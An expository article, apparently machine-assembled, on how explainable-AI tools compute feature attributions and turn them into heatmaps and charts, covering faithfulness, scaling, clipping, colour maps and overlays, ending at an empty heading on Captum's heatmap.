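# How explainable-AI interfaces display feature attributions: design choices, user understanding and faithfulness

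## What attribution displays show and what can go wrong

Explainable AI tries to make the outputs of complex machine-learning models understandable to people, and feature attribution is one of its most widely used techniques. An attribution is a positive or negative score for how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output. The part may be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review or a column in a bank's table of applicants. Even a small photograph yields tens of thousands of scores, so few people read them directly. Instead, they look at a saliency map for an image (usually a heatmap laid over the photograph), highlighted words for a text or a bar chart for a table.

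Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution formally. A model is a function F that turns an input x, with n features, into a number. Someone also chooses a second input x′, the baseline, which stands for "feature absent". The attribution is a list of n numbers, each the contribution of one feature to F(x) relative to that baseline. They defend the need for a baseline by analogy with blame, since people who blame an outcome on a cause compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause.

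### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a linear formula and turns down anyone below 40:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

One applicant earns 60 thousand, has missed three payments and has been in the job for four years, which gives a score of 34. The average applicant earns 40 thousand, has missed one payment and has been in the job for five years, which gives a score of 42. With the average applicant as the baseline, the attributions have to account for a difference of −8.

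| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Weight × difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 60 | 40 | 0.5 × 20 | +10 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −8 × 2 | −16 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 5 | 2 × −1 | −2 |
| Sum | | | | −8 |

Each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the baseline value. Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for linear models with independent features. Even in a linear model, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an applicant with zeros in every column, years in the job would score +8 instead of −2.

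Dividing a linear model's output among its features is easy because the effect of one feature never depends on the others. In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on its neighbours, and no single way of dividing up the output is obviously right, so there are several competing methods.

### How the common methods get their scores

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* that, for an image classifier, it represents how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class. For the lender's formula, the gradients are the weights, 0.5, −8 and 2, which are the same for every applicant. They measure sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. Gradient maps of images also tend to look speckled, and gradients can miss a feature altogether when the output has levelled off.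 Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. For the function just described, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software samples a limited number of points on the line, and *Axiomatic Attribution* reports that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. *Visualizing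 the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500 points and recommends completeness as a check, with more points sampled if the sum is far from the actual change.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a method based on cooperative game theory. It starts from the model's average prediction, then reveals the input's features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. Because the order matters in most models, a feature's final score is its average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only solution that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution.

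However, two methods can divide the same total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients attributes the full change of 1 to the first number, because that number determines the output all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Averaging each number's effect over both orders of switching them from zero to their actual values gives each one half. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

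*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME divides the input into parts, which are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes thousands of copies with random words deleted or patches greyed out, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies that most resemble the original more heavily. The weights of the linear model are the attributions. LIME caps their number to keep the explanation short, at ten in most of the paper's experiments.

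Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers record in small grids where various patterns occur in the picture. The method takes the last layer of these grids, averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get its weight, and adds the weighted grids together. It then sets every negative value to zero, on the reasoning that negative regions probably belong to other classes. For VGG, a standard network, the result has 14 × 14 cells. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The soft edges of the red areas in the display come from this enlargement and carry no information about the model.

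| Method | Sign of scores | What the scores add up to | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Positive and negative | Nothing in particular | One per pixel or feature |
| Integrated Gradients | Positive and negative | Output minus output at the baseline | One per pixel or feature |
| SHAP | Positive and negative | Output minus average prediction | One per feature |
| LIME | Positive and negative | The output, only roughly | One per word or patch |
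| Grad-CAM | Positive only | Nothing in particular | Coarse grid, enlarged |

LIME's scores add up only roughly to the model's output because, as Lundberg and Lee point out, its inventors chose the weighting of the altered copies of the input and the penalty on complexity by rule of thumb, which doesn't guarantee an exact match. A heatmap rarely shows any of this. An unlit region in a Grad-CAM map may have had no effect on the output, or it may have been strong evidence against the class.

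### From the model to the reader's belief

An attribution method computes scores from a model, software turns the scores into a picture, and a person reads the picture and forms a view of the model. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe much the same three steps in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*. They insist on distinguishing an attribution method that distorts the model from a visualisation that distorts the scores, which matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes.

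The step from model to scores fails when the scores are unfaithful to the model. In the flat function above, for example, the gradient is zero although the output is due entirely to that feature, and changing the display's colours cannot correct the score.

Even if the scores are fine, the display may distort them. If the lender's software draws the three attributions as bars of length 16, 10 and 2, without their signs, the applicant's income appears to be the second-largest factor in the rejection, although it raised the score by 10 points. Colour scales and clipping (setting extreme scores to a threshold value before assigning colours) can distort scores more subtly.

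Users can misread an accurate chart of faithful scores. In our example, each year in the current job adds 2 points, and the applicant's four years are one fewer than average, so the chart shows "years in current job: −2". An applicant who took this as a penalty for staying in a job, and changed jobs as a result, would lose another 8 points. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two broader problems, drawn from research on automation. People may stop looking at a display they find cluttered (disuse), and a display that designers have tuned to highlight what people already consider important may confirm a mistaken opinion (misuse).

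*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a conceptual framework for explanation methods, similarly separates evidence, its presentation and the recipient's reading of it. Two people can interpret the same display differently, and Zhong treats readers' understanding as an empirical question, since making information visible does not guarantee that they understand it. That seems right, and it is a reason to run experiments with readers as well as prove results about methods.

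It is often hard to tell which step has failed. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a goldfinch highlights the green background. The network may use foliage to recognise goldfinches, or the method may have produced an artefact. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2017 with an image of a cabbage butterfly, in which the leaf also received high scores. They thought the leaf might well be legitimate context. They reported that they could not think of an empirical test to distinguish errors in the model from errors in the method, so they argued from axioms instead. Smilkov and colleagues similarly left open whether the scattered pixels in a gradient map are noise or are what the network uses.

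### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion paper on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Its terms also apply to images and tables. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

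A single classifier is enough to show that a heatmap's plausibility and its faithfulness can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. Suppose this model labels a husky as a wolf. A heatmap that highlights the snow would be faithful, but it would look wrong to anyone who expects the model to use the ears and muzzle. If the heatmap highlighted the whole husky instead, it would look reasonable but misrepresent what the model used.

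Ribeiro and colleagues showed faithful explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the shift, though it is unlikely to account for most of it.

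Heatmaps can also highlight parts of an image that the model doesn't use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) altered a VGG-type network so that the bottom 24% of every image could not affect its output, by permanently fixing the relevant connections at zero. The network still ranked the correct class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time. They then assembled two sets of 100 images, with one animal in the upper part of each image and another of the same kind in the bottom strip. Grad-CAM still highlighted the lower animal. The norm of the heatmap within the bottom strip was about 22% of the norm of the whole heatmap, whereas a faithful map would score zero.

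This happens because Grad-CAM gives each grid one weight for the whole picture, so a pattern that matters at the top of the image also lights up wherever else it occurs. A variant called HiResCAM keeps a separate weight for each cell and scored exactly zero on the same images. But it also blanked out 61% of the image, including areas that could still influence the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that a display can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, although none of the highlights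 would explain how the model worked. They accept that some mismatch with the model is inevitable because explanations simplify, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

Other researchers view plausibility more favourably. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the properties an explanation should have, on the grounds that people accept and interpret explanations more easily when these match their expectations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as complementary, but warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful when the model relies on sensible features, but the two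 goals conflict when it doesn't. For example, the wolf classifier relied on snow, so a display that matched people's expectations would have to leave the snow out.

### Who reads the displays

Developers read attributions to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Developers need to see implausible results like this, even if the display is ugly.

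When a doctor reads a retinal scan with a model's help, Sundararajan and colleagues measure success by the combined accuracy of doctor and model. The doctor can diagnose the disease unaided, and so wants to compare the model's evidence with their own reading. To do this, they need a display that shows recognisable features without obscuring the scan underneath.

Other schemes divide the audience more finely. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) adds regulators and operators. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) distinguishes developers, validators, operators and subjects, but it also cautions that people's goals are a better guide than their job titles. However, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), data scientists have mostly built explanation methods for themselves, and people outside the field do not understand the results.

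Attribution displays probably serve the people affected by a decision worst. Zhong notes that these people may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it. Attributions help only with the first question. Under the lender's formula, the rejected applicant could gain the six points they need with either another 12 thousand in income or three more years in the job. Neither figure appears among the attributions of +10, −16 and −2, and the largest bar on the chart is for missed payments, which the applicant cannot undo.

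## How scores are turned into colours

After an attribution method produces its scores, software turns them into a heatmap in several steps. It reduces the three colour channels to one number per pixel, keeps or drops the minus signs, rescales the numbers, sometimes smooths them, assigns colours and lays the result over the photograph. None of these steps involves the model, yet each can change which areas of the image appear to matter. Smilkov and colleagues discuss these choices in the SmoothGrad paper and call the mapping from numbers to colours "surprisingly nuanced".

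In their 2019 paper on visualisation, Sundararajan and colleagues propose four principles for judging an attribution display. Graphical integrity means that the display shows the scores in their true proportions, so a pixel with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. Coverage is the share of the total attribution that is visible. Morphological clarity means that highlighted features have a clear form, without speckle. Layer separation means that readers can see both the attributions and the photograph underneath. Coverage is their addition, and the other three come from earlier work on information design and computer vision. The principles often conflict, so most of the operations below improve one but weaken another.

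### One score per pixel

Gradient-based methods score the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a colour photograph separately. If the three scores are +30, −25 and +1, their sum is 6, the largest magnitude is 30, and the sum of their absolute values is 56. The pixel could be one of the faintest in the heatmap or one of the brightest, depending on how the scores are combined. *There and Back Again* (2020) compares such rules for the channels inside a network and likens the sum to a vote in which opposing channels cancel out. For a method such as Integrated Gradients, only the plain sum preserves completeness.

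*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) lists the steps in SmoothGrad's recipe: first take the absolute values, then add up the three channels, cap the largest results at the 99th percentile and rescale everything to between 0 and 1.

Whether to drop the sign depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white, so a positive gradient is a positive signal for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, absolute values gave them clearer pictures. They suggest that the gradient's sign depends on context there. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. This argument is much weaker for scores that measure contributions,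 such as SHAP values, because a minus sign means that the feature lowered the output.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares absolute and signed scores on models with a planted hidden trigger, so the researchers know what the model responds to. The two kinds of score highlighted noticeably different regions, and all three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset. Many evaluations drop the sign for convenience. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) drops it partly because some of the methods it compares produce only positive scores. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) drops it because its reference masks show where a signal is but not the direction of its effect on the prediction.

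These are good reasons for a benchmark, but the missing signs mislead a reader as much as they did in the lender's bar chart. Sundararajan and colleagues add that maps without signs can make two very different networks look similar, which matters for the later dispute over randomisation tests. They prefer to show positive scores in green and negative scores in red. They also noticed that negative scores often lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of the edge. These negative scores mostly add clutter. Occasionally a whole feature is negative, which means it counts against the predicted class, and readers ought to see it. Since nobody can know in advance which kind will dominate, the researchers recommend showing experts both signs at first and removing the negative scores if they prove mostly redundant.

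Some maps also multiply each gradient by the pixel's own value. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, this gives the correct contributions. Smilkov and colleagues found that multiplication makes maps of photographs simpler and sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. For example, if the gradient is 0.5 on both sides of a border between black pixels (value 0) and light ones (value 200), the products are 0 and 100, so the map shows a crisp edge where the gradients have none.

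Multiplying by the pixel value also means that pixels coded as zero always score zero. If black is 0 and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will not highlight the ball, and changing the colours later cannot fix this. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline.

### Scaling and clipping

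Suppose five pixels have scores of 50, 10, 4, 2 and −8, and the screen has brightness levels from 0 (black) to 255. The table gives each pixel's brightness under five common treatments. In the first three, the brightness of the −8 pixel depends on the score's magnitude, and the pixel is drawn either in the same colour as the others or in a second colour.

| Treatment | 50 | 10 | 4 | 2 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
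| Divide by the largest magnitude | 255 | 51 | 20 | 10 | 41 |
| Clip at 10, then divide by 10 | 255 | 255 | 102 | 51 | 204 |
| Divide each sign by its own maximum | 255 | 51 | 20 | 10 | 255 |
| Set negative scores to zero, then divide by the maximum | 255 | 51 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Min–max: subtract the minimum, divide by the range | 255 | 79 | 53 | 44 | 0 |

The first row nominally has graphical integrity because brightness is proportional to score, so the score of 10 is a fifth as bright as the score of 50. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that exact integrity is impossible because people do not perceive brightness linearly. But the score of 2 has a brightness of 10, which they regard as indistinguishable from black.

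Clipping at 10 makes all five pixels easy to see, but the reader can no longer tell that the first score is five times the second, and −8 looks almost as strong as 50. If the software also drops the sign, −8 looks like strong support for the prediction.

The third row can mislead readers when a display uses two colours. If green and red each have their own maximum, −8 becomes the brightest possible red and looks as strong as 50 does in green. Dividing positive and negative scores by the same number avoids this.

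Min–max scaling is common in research code but can mislead when scores are signed. The most negative score becomes black, and a score of zero would have a brightness of 35. Pixels with no influence would therefore look faintly lit, while the pixel that counted against the prediction would not be visible.

Real attributions are far more lopsided than these five numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for a photograph that the GoogleNet classifier labelled "fireboat", and drew the positive scores with linear scaling. The map showed the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a map of just the top 500 pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, a map would need to show around 150,000 of about a million pixels to cover 80% of the magnitude,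 but the linearly scaled maps again showed roughly the top 500.

Clipping the highest scores makes weaker pixels easier to see. In an example image of a fireboat, the running total of the positive scores, added from the highest down, reaches 75% at a pixel whose score is about 1/25 of the highest. If the brightest pixel is displayed at 255, this one is at about 10 and looks black. After clipping at the 99th percentile, the maximum is only 5 times this pixel's score, and its brightness rises to about 50, which is visible.

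They describe the drawback of clipping as a loss of integrity for the top 1% of pixels. In an image of a million pixels, that is 10,000 pixels, including all of the 500 or so that stood out in the naive map. After clipping, all 10,000 have the same brightness. This helps a reader see where the evidence is, but the map no longer shows which piece of evidence was decisive.

Smilkov and colleagues also cap scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest and the map may be almost entirely black without a cap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. One outlier can squeeze all the other scores together until they look about equally important, so the picture is no longer faithful to the scores.

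In medical images, the missing detail can matter most. Sundararajan and colleagues' unclipped map of a retinal photograph with severe diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, left out many of the small haemorrhages and swollen vessels that specialists look for. A version clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles highlighted them, although ophthalmologists who later compared the two styles more often preferred the unclipped one. The clipped map also highlighted a notch in the image, which is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspected that some makes of camera had been used more often for certain kinds of case and that the model had learned to use the notch as a clue, which developers would want to know.

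### One image or many

The scaling so far used the scores of a single image. Suppose a second image has scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.08, a hundredth of those in the first. If the software divides each image's scores by that image's maximum, the two heatmaps are identical despite the difference in strength. If it divides both by 50, the first image's maximum, the second image has brightness levels of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which all look black.

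*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this as a problem that researchers have paid little attention to. It proposes dividing a whole set of explanations by a single value, either the maximum over the set or, to limit the effect of outliers, the 99th percentile. This requires magnitudes to be comparable across images, which is reasonable to assume within one attribution method but not between two.

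There is also a statistical objection to dividing by the maximum. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that the expected maximum of a random sample from a normal distribution grows with the sample size, and that dividing by it adds variance to any comparison between maps. In practice, a single pixel can set the brightness of the entire picture, and larger images tend to have more extreme pixels. The paper accepts division by the maximum for displaying maps to people but rejects it for comparing them numerically.

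Scaling each image by its own minimum and maximum also guarantees a bright spot somewhere, even if the model detected nothing relevant. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a network detects a given concept, compared several ways of setting the ends of the scale. With per-image scaling, images that lacked the concept appeared to contain more of it. Its own method fixes the ends for each concept in advance, using example images with the concept and random ones without it.

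Per-image scaling is still common. *Does Explainability Transfer?* applies it to every map because the study compares where methods place their attributions, and differences in overall magnitude would interfere with that comparison. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains a classifier of faults in electrical power signals, also scales each map before drawing it. This is harmless if readers look at one image and only want to locate the evidence. If they look through a series, they need a shared scale or at least a colour bar showing the actual scores.

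### Smoothing, enlarging and outlining

Smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. If a row of pixels has scores 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, averaging each with its two neighbours gives 0, 3, 3, 3, 0. The total is unchanged, but the peak is a third as high, and two pixels that had no attribution now have some. On a map of scattered dots, smoothing produces patches that people can recognise.

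The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If scores of 9 and −9 lie side by side in a row of zeros, the same averaging reduces both to 0. If the software takes absolute values first, both become 6. Where positive and negative scores meet along an edge, averaging first would therefore leave almost nothing visible, while taking absolute values first would produce a solid band. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* takes absolute values first, then smooths them with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) filter 4 mm wide at half its height, and finally scales them by the 99th percentile.

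SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the photograph, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. It therefore uses the model to compute new scores, whereas a smoothing filter only blurs the existing ones. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% was a good compromise between sharpness and structure, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Class activation maps always need enlarging, and their grids can be even coarser than the 14 × 14 cells that Grad-CAM produces for VGG. *F-CAM* (2021) reports that the maps can be up to 32 times smaller than the image in each dimension, which leaves 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Standard enlargement fills in the values between neighbouring cells. If one cell has a score of 10 and the next has 2, the pixel halfway between them gets 6. *F-CAM* notes that this ignores the colour and texture of the object, so the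 highlighted area does not follow its outline.

Researchers have proposed two different remedies. *F-CAM* trains an additional network to draw full-size maps whose boundaries fit the object, so the maps locate objects more accurately. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that ordinary enlargement loses the physical link between a grid cell and the pixels that feed into it. Its method computes each pixel's value from the entire grid, using bell-shaped weights, and does not try to sharpen the map. The second remedy seems more relevant to explanation, because a map that fits the object closely looks more plausible but is weak evidence that the model used the object's outline. Drawing the 49 cells as plain squares would be ugly, but viewers would be unlikely to mistake the squares' edges for boundaries the model had used.

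Thresholding removes every score below a cut-off. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* kept only scores above the 99th percentile for brain scans and the 95th for natural images, because these cut-offs best matched its reference masks in nearly all cases. Higher thresholds left maps too sparse to interpret. Most users have no such masks, so they cannot tune the cut-off this way and may choose whichever map looks best.

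Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, show that thresholding and clipping are two settings of one function. After scaling the scores to between 0 and 1, the designer picks a lower and an upper point. Scores below the lower point become 0, scores above the upper point become 1, and those in between rise linearly from 0 to 1. In the example with a maximum of 50, clipping at 10 means setting the upper point to 0.2. If the two points coincide, the heatmap becomes a mask, with each pixel either on or off. With a cut-off at 0.1, the pixels scoring 50 and 10 are on and the rest are off. Contour lines are a compromise between a heatmap and a mask, and Zhao and colleagues draw five of them at evenly spaced scores.

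To improve morphological clarity, Sundararajan and colleagues use two standard image-processing operations. Closing fills small holes by growing each highlighted region by a few pixels and then shrinking it by the same amount. Opening shrinks the regions first, which removes isolated specks, and then grows the remaining regions back.

To draw outlines, the software turns the scores into a mask, groups touching pixels into regions, adds up the attribution within each region and keeps the regions with the highest totals. It then erases their interiors so that only the borders remain. Readers can see the photograph inside each outline, but not how the scores vary there. Because regions are ranked by their totals, a large region of weak scores can outrank a small region of strong ones.

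Tidying a map into clean shapes can make it less accurate, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, because the network may rely on a texture that looks like noise. They suggest giving users a separate control for the tidying operations.

### Choosing the colours

To display scores in colour, software needs a colour map, a rule that assigns a colour to each value on the scale. *Good Colour Maps* (Kovesi, 2015) treats a colour map as a line through a three-dimensional space of colours, whose dimensions are lightness, red to green, and yellow to blue. Viewers see boundaries that aren't in the data where the colours change quickly along the line, and miss real differences where the colours hardly change. Kovesi found that these flat spots commonly hide features as large as a tenth of the data range.

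The rainbow map has both faults. It runs from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red, and its usual software version is called jet. Lightness rises up to yellow and then falls towards red, so the most eye-catching colour is partway up the scale instead of at the top. Kovesi finds that cyan, yellow and red create false features, and that the green between cyan and yellow creates a flat spot. The colours also have no natural order, so few people could say without a legend whether green means more than red. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) calculates that the resulting visual error can exceed 7% of the displayed range.

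Enlarging a Grad-CAM map produces scores that fall smoothly from a peak. The rainbow colour map shows them as a red disc with a yellow ring in a field of blue. The ring marks the score at which the software switches from red to yellow, and a different clipping threshold would move it. Viewers can easily mistake the ring for the border of the evidence, although the scores don't change abruptly there.

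A perceptually uniform map avoids this by giving equal steps in the score equal steps in perceived colour. Viridis, cividis and batlow do this, and they also get steadily lighter from one end to the other. Kovesi argues that lightness matters most for fine detail. The standard formulas for colour difference come from experiments with large patches, but the eye is poor at resolving small patterns that differ only in hue. Red–green and blue–yellow stripes merge at about 11 or 12 pairs per degree of vision, and a degree is roughly a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. Pixel-level attributions are often that fine, so a colour map that varied only in hue would blur them.

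Kovesi also provides a test image that most people could use to spot a bad colour map in a few seconds. The image is a gradual ramp from the lowest value on the left to the highest on the right, with fine ripples added. The ripples are a tenth of the full range in height at the top of the image and fade to nothing at the bottom. With a good colour map, the ripples are equally visible from left to right and the bottom edge is featureless.

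The case against rainbow colour maps is slightly weaker than the guidelines suggest. Borland and Taylor's *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful* sets out the classic objections, but Reda's *Rainbow Colormaps* describes the experimental evidence as mixed. Reda counted the distinct colour categories in several maps and found six in jet, four in viridis and two in a map of blues. In crowdsourced experiments, maps with more categories helped people notice differences in the overall distribution of the data but made them less likely to notice small local ones. Participants also became more discerning when they could switch between two maps.

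People usually use a saliency map to answer a local question, such as whether the model used the animal's ear or the fence behind it. Reda's results therefore support a uniform colour map with few distinct colours as the default. They also suggest that a rainbow version could be useful as a second view.

Even a uniform colour map can work badly if the scores use only a small part of it. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measure how visible the variation in a picture is at each point. For a single set of values, they multiply how fast the colour map changes at the point's value by how steeply the data change there. They compared eight colour maps on several datasets. The spectral map ranked second for telling values apart when they ignored the data, but dropped considerably on a dataset whose values bunched together.

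Attributions also bunch together. In the worked example, linear scaling puts 10, 4 and 2 in the bottom fifth of the scale, so they share a fifth of the colours, leaving the rest for a single pixel. Clipping gives the small scores more of the colour map. Histogram equalisation, an older technique that Duan and colleagues discuss, assigns colours according to how common the values are. It would space our five pixels evenly by the rank of their magnitudes, at 51, 102, 153, 204 and 255. This would make good use of the colour map, but a score of 50 would look only slightly stronger than a score of 10.

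### Signed scores and colour vision

Signed scores need a diverging colour map, which has a neutral colour in the middle and a different colour towards each end. Smilkov and colleagues used one that ran from blue through grey to red to compare the evidence for two classes in the same photograph. They scaled each class's attribution map to between 0 and 1 and subtracted one from the other, so grey marked the pixels where the two values were equal.

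Zero has to fall exactly on the neutral colour, and Kovesi warns that software often shifts it by rescaling the data first. For the five scores, min–max scaling puts the midpoint of the colour map at 21, halfway between −8 and 50. On a blue–white–red map, the scores of 10, 4 and 2 would then appear blue, as if they counted against the prediction. Running the scale from −50 to 50 fixes this, even though no pixel scores near −50.

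The blue–white–red map has other weaknesses. Its lightness rises to white and then falls abruptly, which creates a false line at zero. Kovesi recommends smoothing the reversal slightly, but scores just above and just below zero are still hard to tell apart because their colours are about equally light. The pure blue of a computer screen is also darker than the pure red, with a lightness of 32 against 53 on a scale of 100, so equal and opposite scores don't look equally strong unless the designer matches the lightness of the two end colours. Kovesi suggests wider use of a map from blue through grey to yellow, which gets lighter throughout and so has no reversal. In a gravity survey of West Africa, this map made features near zero easier to interpret.

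About 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, according to Crameri and colleagues, and many of them cannot read maps that combine red and green of similar lightness. Sundararajan and colleagues propose green for positive scores and red for negative ones, which these readers may be unable to tell apart.

Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow (2018), in *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency*, designed cividis to solve this problem for unsigned scores. They simulated how an existing colour map appears to someone with complete red–green colour blindness, spaced the simulated colours evenly and made brightness increase linearly. Cividis runs from dark blue to yellow and looks nearly the same to people with and without the deficiency. They add that brightness can be compared between images only if the images use the same scale, so a good colour map does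 not make up for normalising each image separately.

However, cividis has not clearly helped people read explanations. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps in cividis and two diverging colour maps to 455 online participants, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was correct. Their accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, with no significant difference between colour maps. Participants with an impairment were less confident and reported more effort throughout, and the gap in confidence was wider with cividis than with the plain blue–white–red map.

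The study is weak evidence against accessible colours in general. When almost everyone is guessing, no colour map can show an advantage in accuracy. Cividis also has no neutral colour to mark zero, so for signed scores, switching to it from a diverging map removes information as well as changing the colours. But the study is a warning that a colour map can satisfy the theory of perception without making an explanation easier to use.

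### Laying the map over the photograph

The final step overlays the heatmap on the image, usually by making the heatmap partly transparent, and this can hide much of the difference between strong and weak attributions that the earlier steps made visible. If the software blends the two equally, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a weak attribution of 51 over a pale patch of sky at 200 gives about 126. The strongest possible attribution, 255, over a dark patch at 20 gives about 138. The scores differ by a factor of five, but the two patches are almost equally bright. Viewers can then tell them apart only by tint, which the eye judges poorly in small areas.

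Sundararajan and colleagues convert the photograph to greyscale before overlaying the attributions, so that the two sets of colours do not clash. This makes the heatmap easier to read, but the photograph loses its colour and the bright overlay still covers parts of it. Their alternatives are to let users switch between the photograph and the map with a click, or to draw only the outlines of important regions.

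Another possibility, based on Kovesi's work on terrain maps, is to use colours of constant lightness. Hill shading conveys the shape of the land through light and dark, so colours that vary in lightness interfere with it, while colours of constant lightness leave it intact. They might also preserve the detail in a photograph, though fine patterns in the attributions would then be very hard to see.

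Whatever the method, readers also need to know which class the colours refer to, because a classifier scores every class and a heatmap normally explains just one. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend printing the class name and its prediction score beside the map, and noting whether the colours distinguish positive from negative attributions. Their own example also lists the visualisation settings, so a reader could see, for instance, whether the brightest pixels had been clipped.

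## What existing tools display by default

Someone who calls a plotting function without changing its settings gets its default colours, cut-offs and handling of negative values. Other software often uses the same defaults. Alibi Explain, a library from Seldon, has the same main heatmap defaults as Captum, Meta's open-source package for explaining PyTorch models. The developers of shapiq adapted their waterfall chart from the SHAP package and kept its ten-row limit, and the data platform Snowflake uses SHAP's threshold in its force plots. Code and documentation can show what a tool draws, but not how many users change the settings or what readers conclude from the plot.

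The defaults described below are recent but could change with any release. Anaconda, which distributes Python packages, listed Captum 0.9.0 in May 2026, but Captum publishes its plotting code without a version number. SHAP's *Release notes* date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026.

### Captum's heatmap

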